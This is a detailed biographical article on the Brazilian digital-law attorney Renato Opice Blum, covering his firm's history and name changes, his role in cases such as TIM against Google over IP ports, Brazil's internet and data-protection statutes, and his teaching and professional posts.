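# The career of Renato Opice Blum, Brazilian digital-law attorney

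## How did Renato Opice Blum train, and how did he build his law firm?

Renato Opice Blum is an attorney and economist in São Paulo who has practised digital law since the late 1990s. Digital law (*direito digital*) is the Brazilian term for legal work involving the internet, software, data and electronic evidence. In the early 2000s lawyers often called it electronic law (*direito eletrônico*), the term used in the titles of books he published in 2001 and 2006. He co-founded a firm devoted to the field in 1997 and is now its chairman. He is registered with the São Paulo section of the Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil (OAB), the bar association to which all practising lawyers in Brazil must belong. Outside opinion of his work comes mostly from legal directories, which rank lawyers and firms largely on firms' submissions and clients' comments. Nearly all other information about his early career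 comes from him or his firm.

### Education

The profile on the website of his firm, Opice Blum, gives the fullest list of his studies. It starts with a 1990 course called "Business Initiation and Development" at FAAP (Fundação Armando Alvares Penteado), a private college in São Paulo. It then lists his first degrees, in economics from FAAP in 1994 and in law from FMU (Faculdades Metropolitanas Unidas, another private São Paulo institution) in 1995. A Brazilian law degree normally takes five years, so he probably studied for both degrees at once for most of that time.

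In 1996 he took a course at ESMP/SP, the school of the state's public prosecutors. The firm translates its title as "Penal Relief of Diffuse and Collective Interests", which seems to mean the use of criminal law to protect interests that a whole group shares, such as those of consumers. He then studied civil procedure, the rules courts follow in non-criminal disputes. The profile lists a "Specialization in Civil Procedural Law" at PUC/SP, the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, under both 2000 and 2003. These entries could be two courses, the start and end of one, or a mistake. A mistake is quite possible, because the English text also repeats the same ranking for banking work seven times under 2019. It is safer to credit him with only one specialisation.

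The remaining entries are mostly short courses. He took one at the University of Pittsburgh in 2000 ("Essentials in Accounting, Economics and Org.") and two at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a business and economics school, on distance tutoring (2003) and the methodology of higher education (2004). In 2012 he took a "Legal Specialist Certification Course" with Black Duck, an American company whose tools check software for open-source components and their licences. An entry for Eastern Illinois University has no date or course title of its own. His highest and most recent listed degree is a "Master of Science in Business Administration" from Florida Christian University in 2014, when he had been running a law firm for seventeen years. The newest publications in the profile date from 2020, so it may omit later studies.

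### From three people to sixty

He founded the firm two years after earning his law degree. In an undated interview, Marcopolis' *Digital Rights in Brazil*, he recalled that it began in 1997 with only three people and started to grow after 1999, as Brazilians began using the internet for commerce. The firm first worked on contracts and later took on litigation, including privacy disputes. The founding year rests on the firm's own account, though that account has been consistent. The firm's description of itself on BCG Attorney Search also gives 1997, and in 2017 the firm marked its twentieth anniversary with a collection of articles.

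About sixty people worked at the firm by the time of the interview, which probably took place between 2010 and 2012. Opice Blum referred to a 2009 change in the law on child pornography as past, and he expected all Brazilian courts to be working electronically by 2015. Brazil had no data protection law yet and was still drafting its rules on internet crime. Congress passed a cybercrime statute at the end of 2012, and in 2013 he published an article on whether the new law on electronic crimes was sufficient.

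He told Marcopolis that the firm had, on average, 2,000 companies as clients, each with "two or three cases". That makes 4,000 to 6,000 cases, or roughly 70 to 100 for every member of staff, including non-lawyers. He also estimated that there were about 50,000 such cases in Brazil, which would give his firm around a tenth of them. These are a founder's round figures, given in conversation, and they are hard to assess without knowing what he counted as a case, since a request to take down a fake profile takes far less work than a long fraud suit. He said about 40% of the clients were multinationals from the United States and Europe, and most of the others were medium-sized or large Brazilian companies.

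These clients brought him much the same problems: leaks of confidential information, attacks on a company's reputation, internet banking fraud, and the copying of content without permission. He thought the last was perhaps the most common.

In several of these problems, the company can see the damage but does not know who did it. Its lawyers then ask a judge to order the internet provider to hand over its information about the user. The provider is not the defendant, and in Opice Blum's experience it was usually outside Brazil. He told Marcopolis that clients could trace the source of a leak within two or three days, and that a search and seizure could follow. A specialist in civil procedure would plausibly do well in this business, since much depends on how quickly a lawyer can get the right order from the right court.

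Opice Blum could not plead in American courts, so a client with a case there had to hire an American attorney. He found partner attorneys abroad largely by speaking at conferences. He also mentioned that the firm had branches outside Brazil, "in the United States, for example", but did not describe them.

### The other founding partner

The firm names José Roberto Opice Blum as a second founder. According to the firm, he graduated in law in Santos in 1966, taught civil procedure, and served for 24 years as an appellate judge in the state of São Paulo. From 1979 to 1983 he advised the presidency of the state's court of appeals. The firm also describes him as one of those responsible for computerising the courts, but it does not say what he did or when. Neither man's profile mentions a family relation between them.

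A partner who had spent decades on the bench would have been useful to a new specialist firm, especially if he had helped to bring computers into the courts. It is less clear how the two founders divided the work in the early years. According to his profile, José Roberto was working in the São Paulo city government in 1997, as executive secretary of the regional administrations, and Renato did not name the three people the firm began with. The profile also lists José Roberto as a founding partner of Opice Blum Interconsulting Corp. in Orlando, Florida. This may be the American branch Renato had in mind, but neither man connects the two.

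### Four names

The firm has changed its name at least three times, and the first two changes track the departure of partners.

When the anniversary collection appeared in 2017, the firm was called Opice Blum, Bruno, Abrusio e Vainzof. The added names belonged to Marcos Bruno, Juliana Abrusio and Rony Vainzof. Bruno and Abrusio had long worked with Renato, and the three had edited a manual of electronic law in 2006. A profile of him from ITechLaw, the International Technology Law Association, uses the four-part name and lists his books from 2020, so the firm kept that name until at least then.

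Abrusio left first, probably in 2020 or later, since the firm's name still included hers that year. She joined Machado Meyer, a separate firm despite its full name, Machado Meyer Sendacz e Opice. Legal 500, one of the main legal directories, lists her as a partner there in *Juliana Abrusio* and in a later profile. Her old firm became Opice Blum, Bruno e Vainzof. That name appears in *Rony Vainzof*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), and in The Latican American Lawyer's *Banca Opice Blum has a new partner*, a notice that the firm had promoted the data protection lawyer Henrique Fabretti Moraes to partner. The notice is undated, but the firm's name suggests it was published after Abrusio left and before Vainzof did.

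Vainzof left in 2023. In August of that year, according to Legal 500, he and Caio César Carvalho Lima founded VLK Advogados, a boutique that practises only digital law. Both came from the firm listed in the directory as Opice Blum e Bruno, so it was probably using that name, its third, by about then. The specialised firm had lost two name partners within a few years, one to a large general firm with a digital practice and the other to set up a direct competitor.

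The last change, to Opice Blum Advogados, was different because Bruno stayed after his name was dropped. The firm's 2026 website still lists him as a partner. The site credits its design to FutureBrand, a branding agency, so the firm more likely shortened its name for marketing than because of a quarrel. The date of the change is uncertain. Chambers, the other main directory, uses the short name in an entry on a settlement the firm negotiated for the telecommunications company Claro, after an incident involving CrowdStrike and Microsoft caused financial damage. If that was the worldwide computer outage of July 2024, the entry must have been written after it.

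### The firm in 2026

Opice Blum's *Technology, Media, and Entertainment*, a page on the firm's 2026 website, lists Renato as founding partner and chairman, José Roberto as founding partner, and Henrique Fabretti as partner and CEO. If the promotion notice dates from between Abrusio's departure and Vainzof's, Fabretti went from new partner to CEO in about six years at most. The firm does not explain how the chairman and CEO divide its management, but going by the usual meaning of the titles, Fabretti would probably run it day to day. The page also lists Bruno, Alessandra Borelli, Camilla Jimene, Danielle Serafino and Florence Terada as partners.

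The firm has three offices, all in the city of São Paulo, including one in the startup centre Cubo Itaú. Opice Blum's *Our Manifesto* sums up its services as digital law, data protection and innovation, but the firm also covers banking regulation, the taxation of software and crypto-assets, advertising rules and training courses for clients' employees. Three litigation teams, called Scale, Special and Standard, handle disputes. Data protection has grown into a business of its own since Brazil passed its general data protection law, the LGPD, in 2018. Renato had complained to Marcopolis in the early 2010s that Congress had taken too long over such a law. Besides advising on the LGPD, the firm will act as a client's data protection officer, the person responsible for how an organisation handles personal data.

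In 2026 the firm's independence came into question when Cescon Barrieu, a business law firm, announced the "integration" of Opice Blum, as Maldonado reports in *Cescon Barrieu expands its digital law practice*. Cescon Barrieu has offices in five Brazilian cities and in Toronto, according to the description it supplies to Chambers. Its managing partner, Alexandre Barreto, claimed that the combination created the largest digital law structure in Brazil. Renato said it joined his firm's pioneering expertise to the "institutional strength of a Big Law firm". Neither man explained the terms, and Maldonado does not report whether the Opice Blum name will survive.

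The press has since described him in both ways. On 17 September 2026, de Souza (2026), in *Renato Opice Blum*, called him a partner of Cescon Barrieu and the founding partner of Opice Blum Advogados, so the announcement had probably come by then. On 1 November, Money Report's *Renato Opice Blum* described him as founding partner and chairman of Opice Blum Advogados and did not mention Cescon Barrieu. The two descriptions are compatible if the older firm keeps its name and officers inside the larger one, at least for a time.

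### What the directories say of him

Directory rankings are easy to over-read because firms choose much of the evidence behind them. A firm typically submits an account of its recent work and the names of clients who are willing to comment. The directory's researchers speak to some of those clients and to other lawyers, then decide how to sort firms and individuals into numbered groups, with 1 at the top. A directory's website may also print text supplied by the firm. Abrusio's Legal 500 profile, for instance, carries a note that Machado Meyer supplied the content, whereas Legal 500 states in *Opice Blum Advogados* that its own research team collated the firm's client testimonials independently.

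Chambers ranks Renato in Band 3 for data protection in Brazil and Band 4 for technology. In both fields it credits him with expertise in "legal design and contentious matters", meaning making legal documents easier to understand and handling disputes. It quotes an unnamed source who calls him a point of reference in Brazil and abroad, and a mentor whose example his team follows. The source could as easily be a colleague as a client. Chambers lists Fabretti as "Up and Coming" in data protection. It ranks the firm in Band 4 for technology, level with Machado Meyer, where Abrusio now works.

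The other directory, Legal 500, is more specific about his job. It lists him as head of the technology practice, with Bruno and Serafino as co-heads, and describes him as an expert in digital law and intellectual property. Its entry on cybersecurity and privacy lists him as co-lead with Fabretti, and names Fabretti as the contact for data protection and artificial intelligence. According to its page *Renato Opice Blum*, Best Lawyers, a directory that relies on the opinion of other lawyers, has included him since 2013 for technology law and four other fields, among them media and entertainment.

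These entries describe a well-regarded specialist ranked below a number of Brazilian competitors. Legal 500's *TMT* ranking, which covers technology and digital business, places Opice Blum Advogados in the fourth tier and Cescon Barrieu, still a separate entry there, in the third.

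## What part did he play in Brazil's early internet law?

When Opice Blum started his firm in 1997, Brazil had almost no law written for the internet. The Marco Civil da Internet, the statute on the rights and duties of users and providers, was not passed until 2014, although *Atualidades e generalidade sobre o marco civil da internet* (2023) traces the conduct it governs back at least to the 1990s. Before it passed, judges decided internet disputes under general law, using the civil code for damages, the criminal code for fraud and defamation, and the consumer code for services sold to the public. Opice Blum worked on internet law as a litigator, an editor of legal books and a speaker before Congress. There is no sign that he drafted any of the main statutes.

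### General law applied to the internet

When Brazil's new civil code took effect in January 2003, Opice Blum applied articles that don't mention the internet to conduct online. He predicted that the code would change life online more than life offline, according to USP's *Novo Código Civil mudará todo mundo na Web* (2015), a copy of a news item from that week. Article 187 makes it unlawful to exercise a right in a way that clearly exceeds its economic or social purpose, good faith or good morals. He thought this covered spam, and that both the senders and the access providers that carried the messages might have to pay heavy damages. Article 21 lets a judge stop intrusions into private life, which he took to include snooping online. He also expected courts to treat a contract made by chat, or by clicking a link, as if the parties had been in the same room.

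He published a chapter on the new code and electronic law the same year. The Marco Civil later contradicted his view of access providers by exempting them from civil liability for third-party content.

Criminal law was harder to extend to the internet, because a court cannot punish conduct that no statute defines as a crime. In August 2011, Opice Blum spoke at a seminar in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. His slides, *A Lei Contra Cibercrimes* (2011), list the provisions that prosecutors could already use. These punished people who tampered with electoral computers, officials who entered false data in government systems, bankrupts who destroyed electronic accounting records, and people who distributed child pornography online. Each provision covered a particular setting, and none made it a crime in general to break into someone else's computer.

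### The statutes and his books

Congress and the government slowly filled the gaps in the law. The table shows the main laws alongside his publications on the same subjects, as listed on the Opice Blum website.

| Year | Law | His related publications |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Provisional Measure 2,200, on electronic signatures | Chapters on signatures (2001) and digital certification (2002) |
| 2006 | Law 11,419, on electronic court records | *Manual de Direito Eletrônico e Internet* (2006), a general manual |
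| 2012 | Laws 12,735 and 12,737, on computer crime | Chapter on cybercrime (2005); article on the new law (2013) |
| 2014 | Law 12,965, the Marco Civil | Opinion on the bill (2012); chapter on the law and digital education (2015) |
| 2018 | Law 13,709, the LGPD | Commentaries on the GDPR (2018) and the LGPD (2019) |

Opice Blum, an economist as well as a lawyer, published his first listed book, *O Bug do Ano 2000*, in 1999. It covered the legal and economic side of the year 2000 bug, the fear that programs storing years as two digits would fail when 1999 ended. In June 1999 the software industry association, ABES (1999), told its members that two government orders on the bug were unconstitutional. A month later Ribas (1999) described companies such as Telefônica advertising themselves as ready for it. Opice Blum then wrote a four-page chapter on the economics of the bug for a 2000 volume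 on liability for defective equipment and software. Interest in the subject mostly faded after the date passed without much damage.

Electronic signatures stayed relevant for longer. His 2001 chapter on them runs to 88 pages, the longest on the list. That year's provisional measure set up a national system of digital certificates, files that tie a person's identity to a cryptographic key. He later told Marcopolis that a signature made with such a certificate had the same value as one made with pen and paper, which let companies close deals much faster. His firm was still working on the legal validity of electronic signatures in 2019, when it wrote the legal half of OneSpan's *A validade jurídica da assinatura eletrônica*. OneSpan sells signature software, so it had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Brazil passed another law on electronic signatures in 2020.

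The courts moved away from paper just as gradually. In 1999, according to *A teoria geral dos atos processuais praticados por meios eletrônicos*, lawyers were asking whether they could file documents by email, and the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the highest court for questions of federal law, refused to interpret a statute on faxes as allowing it. A 2001 law permitted electronic filing in the federal small-claims courts, and the 2006 statute extended it to the courts generally.

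Sources differ on his role in three books. The firm's list gives *Direito Eletrônico: a internet e os tribunais* ("Electronic Law: the internet and the courts"), a 688-page collection from 2001, under his name alone, without the mark for an edited work. In the 2011 slides he called himself its "coordinator and co-author", which is probably right. The same description covers the 2006 manual he edited with Bruno and Abrusio. But *Crimes Eletrônicos*, his undated slides for the Chamber, lists him simply as "author" of both books and of an official guide for information security managers. Anderson Ramos edited that guide, and the firm's list credits Opice Blum with one chapter.

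Other people also shorten the credits. A reading list for *Fato juridico direito de autor e direitos conexos no meio eletronico*, a master's course at his old law school, FMU, names him as the manual's only author. The list also shows that the book stayed in use for about a decade. The bug book may be the only one he wrote by himself, but this is uncertain because the firm's list omits the editor's mark in other entries. Most of his own writing seems to be in chapters and short articles.

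In 2012, Opice Blum and P. S. Elias published a three-page opinion on the Marco Civil bill in the journal of the Instituto dos Advogados de São Paulo (IASP), a voluntary lawyers' institute. By 2015, the law was in force and the government was preparing a decree to implement it. Opice Blum spoke at a Chamber hearing on the draft, and in his *Projeto de Regulamentação do Marco Civil da Internet* he identified three main points: users' privacy, the liability of providers, and net neutrality, the rule that connection companies must treat all traffic alike.

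By then he had been writing on data protection for some time. In 2014, four years before Brazil had a general data protection statute, he contributed chapters on Brazilian law to two international guides in English. With V. N. Maldonado he edited article-by-article commentaries on the GDPR in 2018 and on the LGPD in 2019. The commentaries followed the order of the laws, since the GDPR began to apply in 2018 and Congress passed the LGPD, which borrows heavily from it, a few months later. He edited two more books in 2020, one of them on the data protection officer.

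### Finding an anonymous user

Most of his clients' problems were familiar wrongs committed with new technology, and the hard part was often finding the culprit. To do that, a lawyer needs the IP address, the number that identifies a device's connection to the internet.

Identifying the person behind a post or message normally takes two court orders. The first requires the company that runs the site or service, such as Google, to disclose the IP address used, with the date and time. The address shows which internet provider the user had, and the second order requires that provider to identify the customer who was using the address at that time. That customer may not be the person who sent it, so the claimant may still need a search of the premises or other evidence.

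Brazilian judges were making such orders well before the Marco Civil. In Tribunal de Justiça do Rio Grande do Sul's *Agravo de Instrumento nº 70018500991* (2007), an appeal court unanimously upheld one that gave Google 24 hours to hand over an email user's details and IP address. Foreign companies often resisted. Opice Blum gave examples in Opice Blum's *Transborder Acess and Jurisdiction* (2012), slides for a Council of Europe event, mostly with the parties' names removed:

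- A beverage company found that an employee had emailed out confidential files, 483 of them if an entry elsewhere in the slides refers to the same case. It traced the address to Google, which refused to identify the user and cited American privacy statutes.
- A medical clinic found posts on Google Maps accusing its main shareholder of paedophilia. Google removed the posts under a court order but would not provide the data on their authors, because the IP addresses were not Brazilian. The clinic was still waiting.
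- In 2009 a São Paulo court upheld an order for the data of a Hotmail user against Microsoft's Brazilian company. The company had suggested writing to Microsoft Corporation in the United States instead.

The examples don't fit well with what he told Marcopolis at about the same time, that clients could trace a leak in two or three days. He was presumably describing cases where the provider cooperated. He did not say whether he or his firm acted in any of the three examples.

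### TIM against Google

Opice Blum represented TIM, a mobile phone company, in the Superior Tribunal de Justiça's *Recurso Especial nº 1.784.156*, decided on 5 November 2019. The judgment lists him first among TIM's lawyers, ahead of Camilla Jimene and Juliana Abrusio, but the order of names does not show who wrote or argued TIM's case.

TIM had a plan for young customers called TIM Beta, which they could join only by playing a game on its website. A blog and a Google Plus page described ways around the game. In August 2015 TIM sued Google to have the pages removed and to identify the people behind them. The trial judge granted most of TIM's requests but did not order Google to disclose the "logical source port" that went with each IP address.

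The port mattered because addresses of the older type, IPv4, had run out, and connection companies were letting many customers share one address until users moved to the newer type, IPv6. The port is an additional number that distinguishes those customers' connections. TIM argued that an address without the port might lead to nobody, or to hundreds of people. Google answered that connection companies, including TIM, had introduced the sharing, and the lower courts agreed that Google had no duty to store ports. The Marco Civil requires providers of sites and services to record the date and time of use "from a given IP address" but does not mention ports.

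The higher court ruled for TIM, five votes to none. Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze reasoned that the Marco Civil divides the records to protect privacy. The connection company may not record which services a customer visits, and each service may record only visits to itself. But he said the law is also meant to let victims identify whoever harmed them. When people share an IP address, the address alone is not enough to identify one of them, so he concluded that the duty to provide the address must include the port.

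TIM won the legal point but did not get the data. The court annulled the trial judgment and sent the case back for evidence on whether Google could technically comply. If Google could not, TIM's claim would become one for damages.

The ruling helps victims of fraud and defamation, as well as anyone else who wants to unmask a critic. Conectas, a human rights organisation, describes a case in which the owner of a website accused of publishing fake news sued Twitter over the Brazilian account of Sleeping Giants, a campaign that warns companies when their advertisements appear on such sites. Twitter had to hand over IP addresses and port numbers, and the court refused to let Conectas and other groups join the case to oppose this. Judges are supposed to guard against misuse. In the Tribunal de Justiça de São Paulo's *Agravo de Instrumento nº 2258514-69.2016.8.26.0000*, a case brought by the politician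 Geraldo Alckmin, Twitter argued that article 22 of the Marco Civil requires detailed reasons for each order. The court accepted that judges could not order disclosure at random, but noted that providers keep users' details precisely so that users can be identified for legal purposes when necessary.

### Two claimed firsts

Opice Blum told Marcopolis that the first lawsuit to seek a Twitter user's IP address came from Brazil, as did the first criminal conviction over AdWords, Google's search advertising system. He gave no names, courts or dates, and did not say he was counsel in either case.

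The best-known early case abroad does not contradict the Twitter claim. On 1 October 2009, in *Donald Blaney v Person(s) unknown*, the English High Court ordered an impersonator on Twitter to reveal their identity. New Law Journal's *Twitter action makes legal history* (2009) called it the first injunction served through a social network. The order did not require Twitter to disclose an IP address, so a Brazilian suit could still have been the first of its kind.

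Brazilian law allows for a conviction over search advertisements. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains in its summary of a later ruling that using fraudulent means to divert a rival's customers is a crime of unfair competition. Buying a competitor's brand as a search keyword can fall under that rule. The only evidence that Brazil was first is his own word.

### Was existing law enough?

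In the interview, he estimated that Brazilian law already covered "about 95%" of conduct involving technology. He said Brazil needed new legislation for the other 5%, but also that it had to develop its legislation "in about 25%". These figures are consistent only if the 25% includes existing rules that needed improvement. He did not explain how he arrived at them, and it is unclear what one would count to do so.

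The 95% figure is defensible as a rough statement about wrongs, since fraud, defamation, breach of confidence and copyright infringement were all unlawful before the internet. In his *Crimes Eletrônicos* slides, Opice Blum reminded the deputies that "the judge decides and interprets", and that the best is the enemy of the good.

But judges can disagree about the result even when a general rule covers the case. *Marco Civil da Internet* (Freitas, 2012), a set of slides by a legislative adviser to the Senate, lists divergent treatment first among the risks of having no specific law. In 2011, for example, general law covered sites' liability for users' posts, but the question was hardly settled. That year Opice Blum showed the Chamber a ruling under which a site had to remove unlawful material as soon as someone reported it, or share liability with the author. The Marco Civil later made sites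 liable in most cases only if they ignored a court order, and the Supreme Court partly undid that rule in 2025.

He correctly identified cybercrime and data protection as gaps in the law, and Congress legislated on both. The data protection gap was much larger than "5%" suggests, since the LGPD applies to nearly every organisation that holds personal data. Berni's (2022) doctoral thesis on whether digital law is a separate discipline bases the field mainly on the LGPD, the Marco Civil and the law on access to public information.

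His complaint about speed is also partly justified. The cybercrime bill he discussed in 2011 dated from 1999. The version then before the Chamber would have punished unauthorised access with one to three years in prison and required access providers to keep connection records for three years. In 2012 Congress passed only a few parts of it, including an article on specialised police teams. A separate law made breaking into a device a crime punishable by three months to a year of detention. Opice Blum asked in the title of his 2013 article whether the new law was sufficient. Congress evidently decided it was not, and in 2021 raised the penalty to between one and four years.

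The delay did some good, though. Critics said the 1999 bill would criminalise ordinary users, and their campaign led to the demand that Brazil pass a law on civil rights online before creating any more criminal offences. Opice Blum proposed speeding up lawmaking with specialised teams of judges, police officers and attorneys in the lower house. For the Marco Civil, the Ministry of Justice instead put the proposal online for public comment from October 2009 to May 2010, and sent Congress a bill in 2011.

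## Where has he taught, and which professional posts has he held?

Opice Blum has mostly taught working professionals, on short or part-time courses at private schools in São Paulo. He had probably started teaching by the early 2000s, when he took courses in how to teach. He has also held posts in lawyers' associations, business federations and international groups concerned with privacy and cybercrime. Most of the evidence comes from short biographies on the websites of his firm, schools and associations, and they differ on which roles he still holds.

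### What a course coordinator does

PUCRS Online's *Pós-Graduação em Direito Digital e LGPD* describes two kinds of postgraduate study in Brazil. *Stricto sensu* courses lead to a master's degree or a doctorate. *Lato sensu* courses, which include specialisations and MBAs, require at least 360 hours and lead to a certificate, so a Brazilian MBA is not a master's degree. LLMs like the one described in Mackenzie's *LLM em Direito Digital* (2022) are not master's degrees either. That course is a 432-hour specialisation run by the university's continuing education office, and its students finish by writing either an academic article or a plan for their own careers.

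The coordinator of such a course is typically someone whose name students recognise, and who chooses the subjects and recruits the teachers. Coordinators may teach only a few classes and often have a full-time job elsewhere. The school can appoint someone else when it revises the course.

None of Opice Blum's biographies mentions a permanent university post, such as *professor titular* at a public university. That rank is the nearest equivalent to the chairs Brazil abolished in 1968, and academics normally reach it only with a doctorate and years of research. The biographies do call him "professor", a word that in Brazil covers anyone who teaches.

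### Courses for lawyers and managers

The best confirmation of his teaching comes from Insper, a private business school. In May 2018, Insper's *Novas leis de proteção e privacidade de dados exigem atualização* named him as coordinator of the school's first extension course on data protection and privacy. The course was meant for lawyers, IT and security staff, human resources specialists and data protection officers. It had 39 class hours, about a tenth of the length of a specialisation. Insper (2018) planned to start it on 21 August, which turned out to be a week after Brazil's president signed the LGPD. The school had opened enrolment three months earlier.

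Insper and the firm still work together, and in February 2026 they held the ninth edition of a joint event on privacy and artificial intelligence at the school. At least seven of the nine speakers in Insper's *9th Privacy & AI Talks* (2026) came from the firm, and Opice Blum gave the closing remarks. Events like this teach people about the law and are also good marketing for the firm.

His role at Escola Paulista de Direito (EPD), a private law school, is harder to confirm. Opice Blum's profile lists him as coordinator of both EPD's MBA in digital law and its MBA in electronic law, which are probably the new and old names of one course. IAPP's *Renato Blum*, a profile written in 2015 or later, also lists him as coordinator of EPD's digital law programme.

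EPD's course documents do not name a coordinator, and *MBA em Direito Digital* (2023), *Pós-Graduação Direito Digital* (2023) and *Pós-Graduação Lato Sensu em Direito Digital* (2025) do not list him as a teacher. His colleagues Florence Terada, Danielle Serafino and Alessandra Borelli each taught a subject in one of the 2023 programmes, and another colleague, Camilla Jimene, taught the opening subject in 2025. The 2025 course also covered how to identify internet users and the difference between IPv4 and IPv6, the central problem in the firm's case for TIM.

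Rony Vainzof was also a coordinator at EPD while still a partner. His IAPP profile calls the course a "Master's program", presumably a loose translation of MBA. The two men may have shared the job or held it one after the other.

For the remaining schools there are only the biographies:

- At FAAP, where he studied economics, he has taught and coordinated "Digital Law in Business: Strategies and Applications" and "Direito 4.0", according to his firm and ITechLaw.
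- At the Brazilian School of Law he has coordinated an LLM in digital law and data protection. The school's Portuguese name is Escola Brasileira de Direito (EBRADI), and EBRADI's *Regulamento* (2026), the rules of a promotion for its tenth-anniversary dinner, identifies it as a brand of the company Brasil Educação S.A. His role there therefore cannot go back much before 2016. He is also its "Regent Patron", apparently an honorary title.
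- At Legal Concept Academy he has coordinated an MBA called "Digital Legal 360°", on data protection, management and innovation.
- The February 2026 profile adds teaching at ESPM, a private school best known for advertising and marketing.

His firm also runs courses through Opice Blum Academy, which lists him as a coordinator of a course for data protection officers. The academy warns that the course is condensed, does not cover the legislation in depth and does not prepare students for the certification exams of EXIN, a Dutch testing body.

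### Judges, engineers and other students

According to his firm, which gives no dates, he has taught an extension course on digital law at Escola Paulista da Magistratura (EPM), the school for judges in the state of São Paulo. In 2020, EPM's journal published an article he co-wrote on the LGPD in the public sector, which links him to the school but doesn't confirm that he taught there. EPM also has a digital law group, according to a lecturer's biography at EMERJ, the equivalent school in Rio de Janeiro. Judges are an important audience for him because they rule on his firm's requests to identify users.

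The firm also lists him as a teacher at the University of São Paulo, under the abbreviation USP/PECE. PECE is the continuing education programme of the university's engineering school, so this was not a post in its law faculty.

His position at Mackenzie, a private university, is uncertain. The firm and the February 2026 profile both list him as a teacher there, but he is not on the list of teachers for the 2022 LLM, which includes both guests and staff. He may have taught in another year or on another course. His former partner Juliana Abrusio is listed as staff on the LLM and shares responsibility for the subjects on the Marco Civil and privacy.

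An earlier biography, at the end of Opice Blum's undated slides on electronic crime, describes more occasional work. It lists him as a guest teacher at FGV, PUC, IBMEC, the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, the technology school FIAP, the bar association's own school and a navy centre for systems analysis. It also calls him a "collaborating professor" at Florida Christian University. If the slides predate the 2012 computer crime laws, as their subject suggests, he taught for that university before it gave him his master's degree in 2014.

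### The bar and the business federations

The OAB admits and disciplines lawyers. Its members elect the leaders of each state section every three years, and those leaders appoint lawyers to commissions that study particular subjects. Opice Blum's posts in the São Paulo section are therefore appointments, not elected offices. He has had at least three:

- first vice-president of the special commission on digital law and compliance, in the older IAPP profile;
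- vice-president of the special commission on law and innovation, in the firm's profile as it stood in May 2024;
- coordinator for innovation and AI within the special commission on technology and innovation, in the profile of February 2026.

Three biographies, the latest online by December 2024, describe Opice Blum as president of the Brazilian Data Protection Association (ABPDados), a private body separate from the ANPD, the government authority that enforces the LGPD. None of them explains how or when he became president.

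He has been active longer in FecomercioSP, which represents the state's commerce and service employers. The slides describe him as president of its information technology council, and the IAPP profile as coordinator of its study commission on digital law. In 2011 he contributed to a book by its law council. The firm later listed him on the federation's startups committee, and by February 2026 he was one of its advisers. By then Henrique Fabretti, the firm's CEO, was vice-president of its legal committee on AI.

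At FIESP, the equivalent federation for industry, he is a director of the defence and security department. The department probably has several directors, since Vainzof's profile lists the same title. Opice Blum is also on the list of arbitrators at FIESP's chamber, so companies can choose him to decide their disputes privately. Positions in these federations normally come by appointment or invitation, and they are useful to a lawyer whose clients are mostly companies.

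### From information technology to neurorights

IASP, founded in 1874, has no power to license or discipline lawyers. Its study commissions write articles and opinions, and their work supports the briefs it files in cases where it is not a party. IASP (2023) includes one such brief, by Marcel Leonardi, from the Supreme Court case that later narrowed the Marco Civil's protection for sites. The volume also lists Opice Blum as a member, along with José Roberto Opice Blum, Abrusio and Vainzof.

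The older IAPP profile lists him as president of IASP's standing commission on information and technology. By December 2024, the website of the Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, listed him as president of IASP's commission on new technologies, neurorights and artificial intelligence, a post he still held in February 2026. IASP's board probably appoints the heads of commissions, because one of its directors is responsible for the commissions.

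Neurorights are proposed legal protections for the brain and for data about its activity. They are meant to address devices that can record or stimulate the nervous system, and AI systems that look for patterns in the recordings. For instance, an employer might use a headset to estimate whether a driver is paying attention. A right to mental privacy would limit what the employer could collect and infer, while other proposed rights would protect people against manipulation of their thoughts. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. In Brazil, some scholars argue that the constitution already protects these interests implicitly.

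The change of commission must have come between 2015, the earliest possible date for the IAPP profile, and December 2024. It probably came in the later part of that period, because lawyers only began to use the term "neurorights" widely after 2017. The firm's May 2024 profile mentions neither presidency, but this is weak evidence because parts of the profile were out of date. IASP may have renamed the old commission or created a new one. The EMERJ biography mentions an IASP "digital law commission", which could be either commission or a third.

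### Posts abroad

Opice Blum was a vice-chair of the American Bar Association (ABA) committee on privacy, e-commerce and data security, which is part of the section on international law. The section's leaders usually appoint vice-chairs, and a committee can have several at once. The ABA is a voluntary association and, unlike the OAB, does not license lawyers.

At ITechLaw, a membership body for technology lawyers, he was vice-chair of the committee that recruits members in South America. By May 2018, Insper was calling him a director of ITechLaw. Insper also called him a director of Europrivacy and of the European Privacy Association, a think tank. That seems to overstate both roles, because his own profiles list him on Europrivacy's board of senior experts and on the think tank's policy and scientific committee.

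Europrivacy is a scheme for certifying that a company's handling of personal data complies with the GDPR. Its expert board advises on the scheme, and members presumably join by invitation. His firm also has an interest in the scheme. At the February 2026 event, one of the firm's partners spoke about a partnership between Opice Blum and Europrivacy.

The firm describes him as an "invited member" of the Octopus Cybercrime Community, an information-sharing network run by the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime. A separate committee of member states decides how the convention develops, so membership of the network does not give him a say in it.

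### Which posts are current?

The biographies conflict most clearly over his ABA post. The IAPP profile and an older Sedona Conference biography both call him a former vice-chair, while the firm's profile lists the post without "former". The firm's listing looks outdated. The profile's opening paragraph, which uses the firm's name from about 2023, omits the ABA post. The post appears only in a list further down, which also uses the old name of the EPD course.

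In the table, "current" means that the February 2026 profile includes the post.

| Post | Latest profile to list it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAB SP, coordinator for innovation and AI | Insper, February 2026 | Current |
| OAB SP, vice-president, law and innovation | Opice Blum, May 2024 | Probably former |
| OAB SP, first vice-president, digital law and compliance | IAPP, 2015 or later | Probably former |
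| IASP, president, new technologies, neurorights and AI | Insper, February 2026 | Current |
| IASP, president, information and technology | IAPP, 2015 or later | Former |
| ABPDados, president | Sedona Conference, December 2024 | Uncertain |
| FecomercioSP, adviser | Insper, February 2026 | Current |
| FIESP, director, defence and security | Insper, February 2026 | Current |
| ABA, committee vice-chair | Opice Blum, May 2024 | Former |
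| ITechLaw, director | Opice Blum, May 2024 | Uncertain |
| ITechLaw, committee vice-chair | Opice Blum, May 2024 | Undated |
| Europrivacy, expert board | Insper, February 2026 | Current |
| Octopus community, invited member | Opice Blum, May 2024 | Undated |

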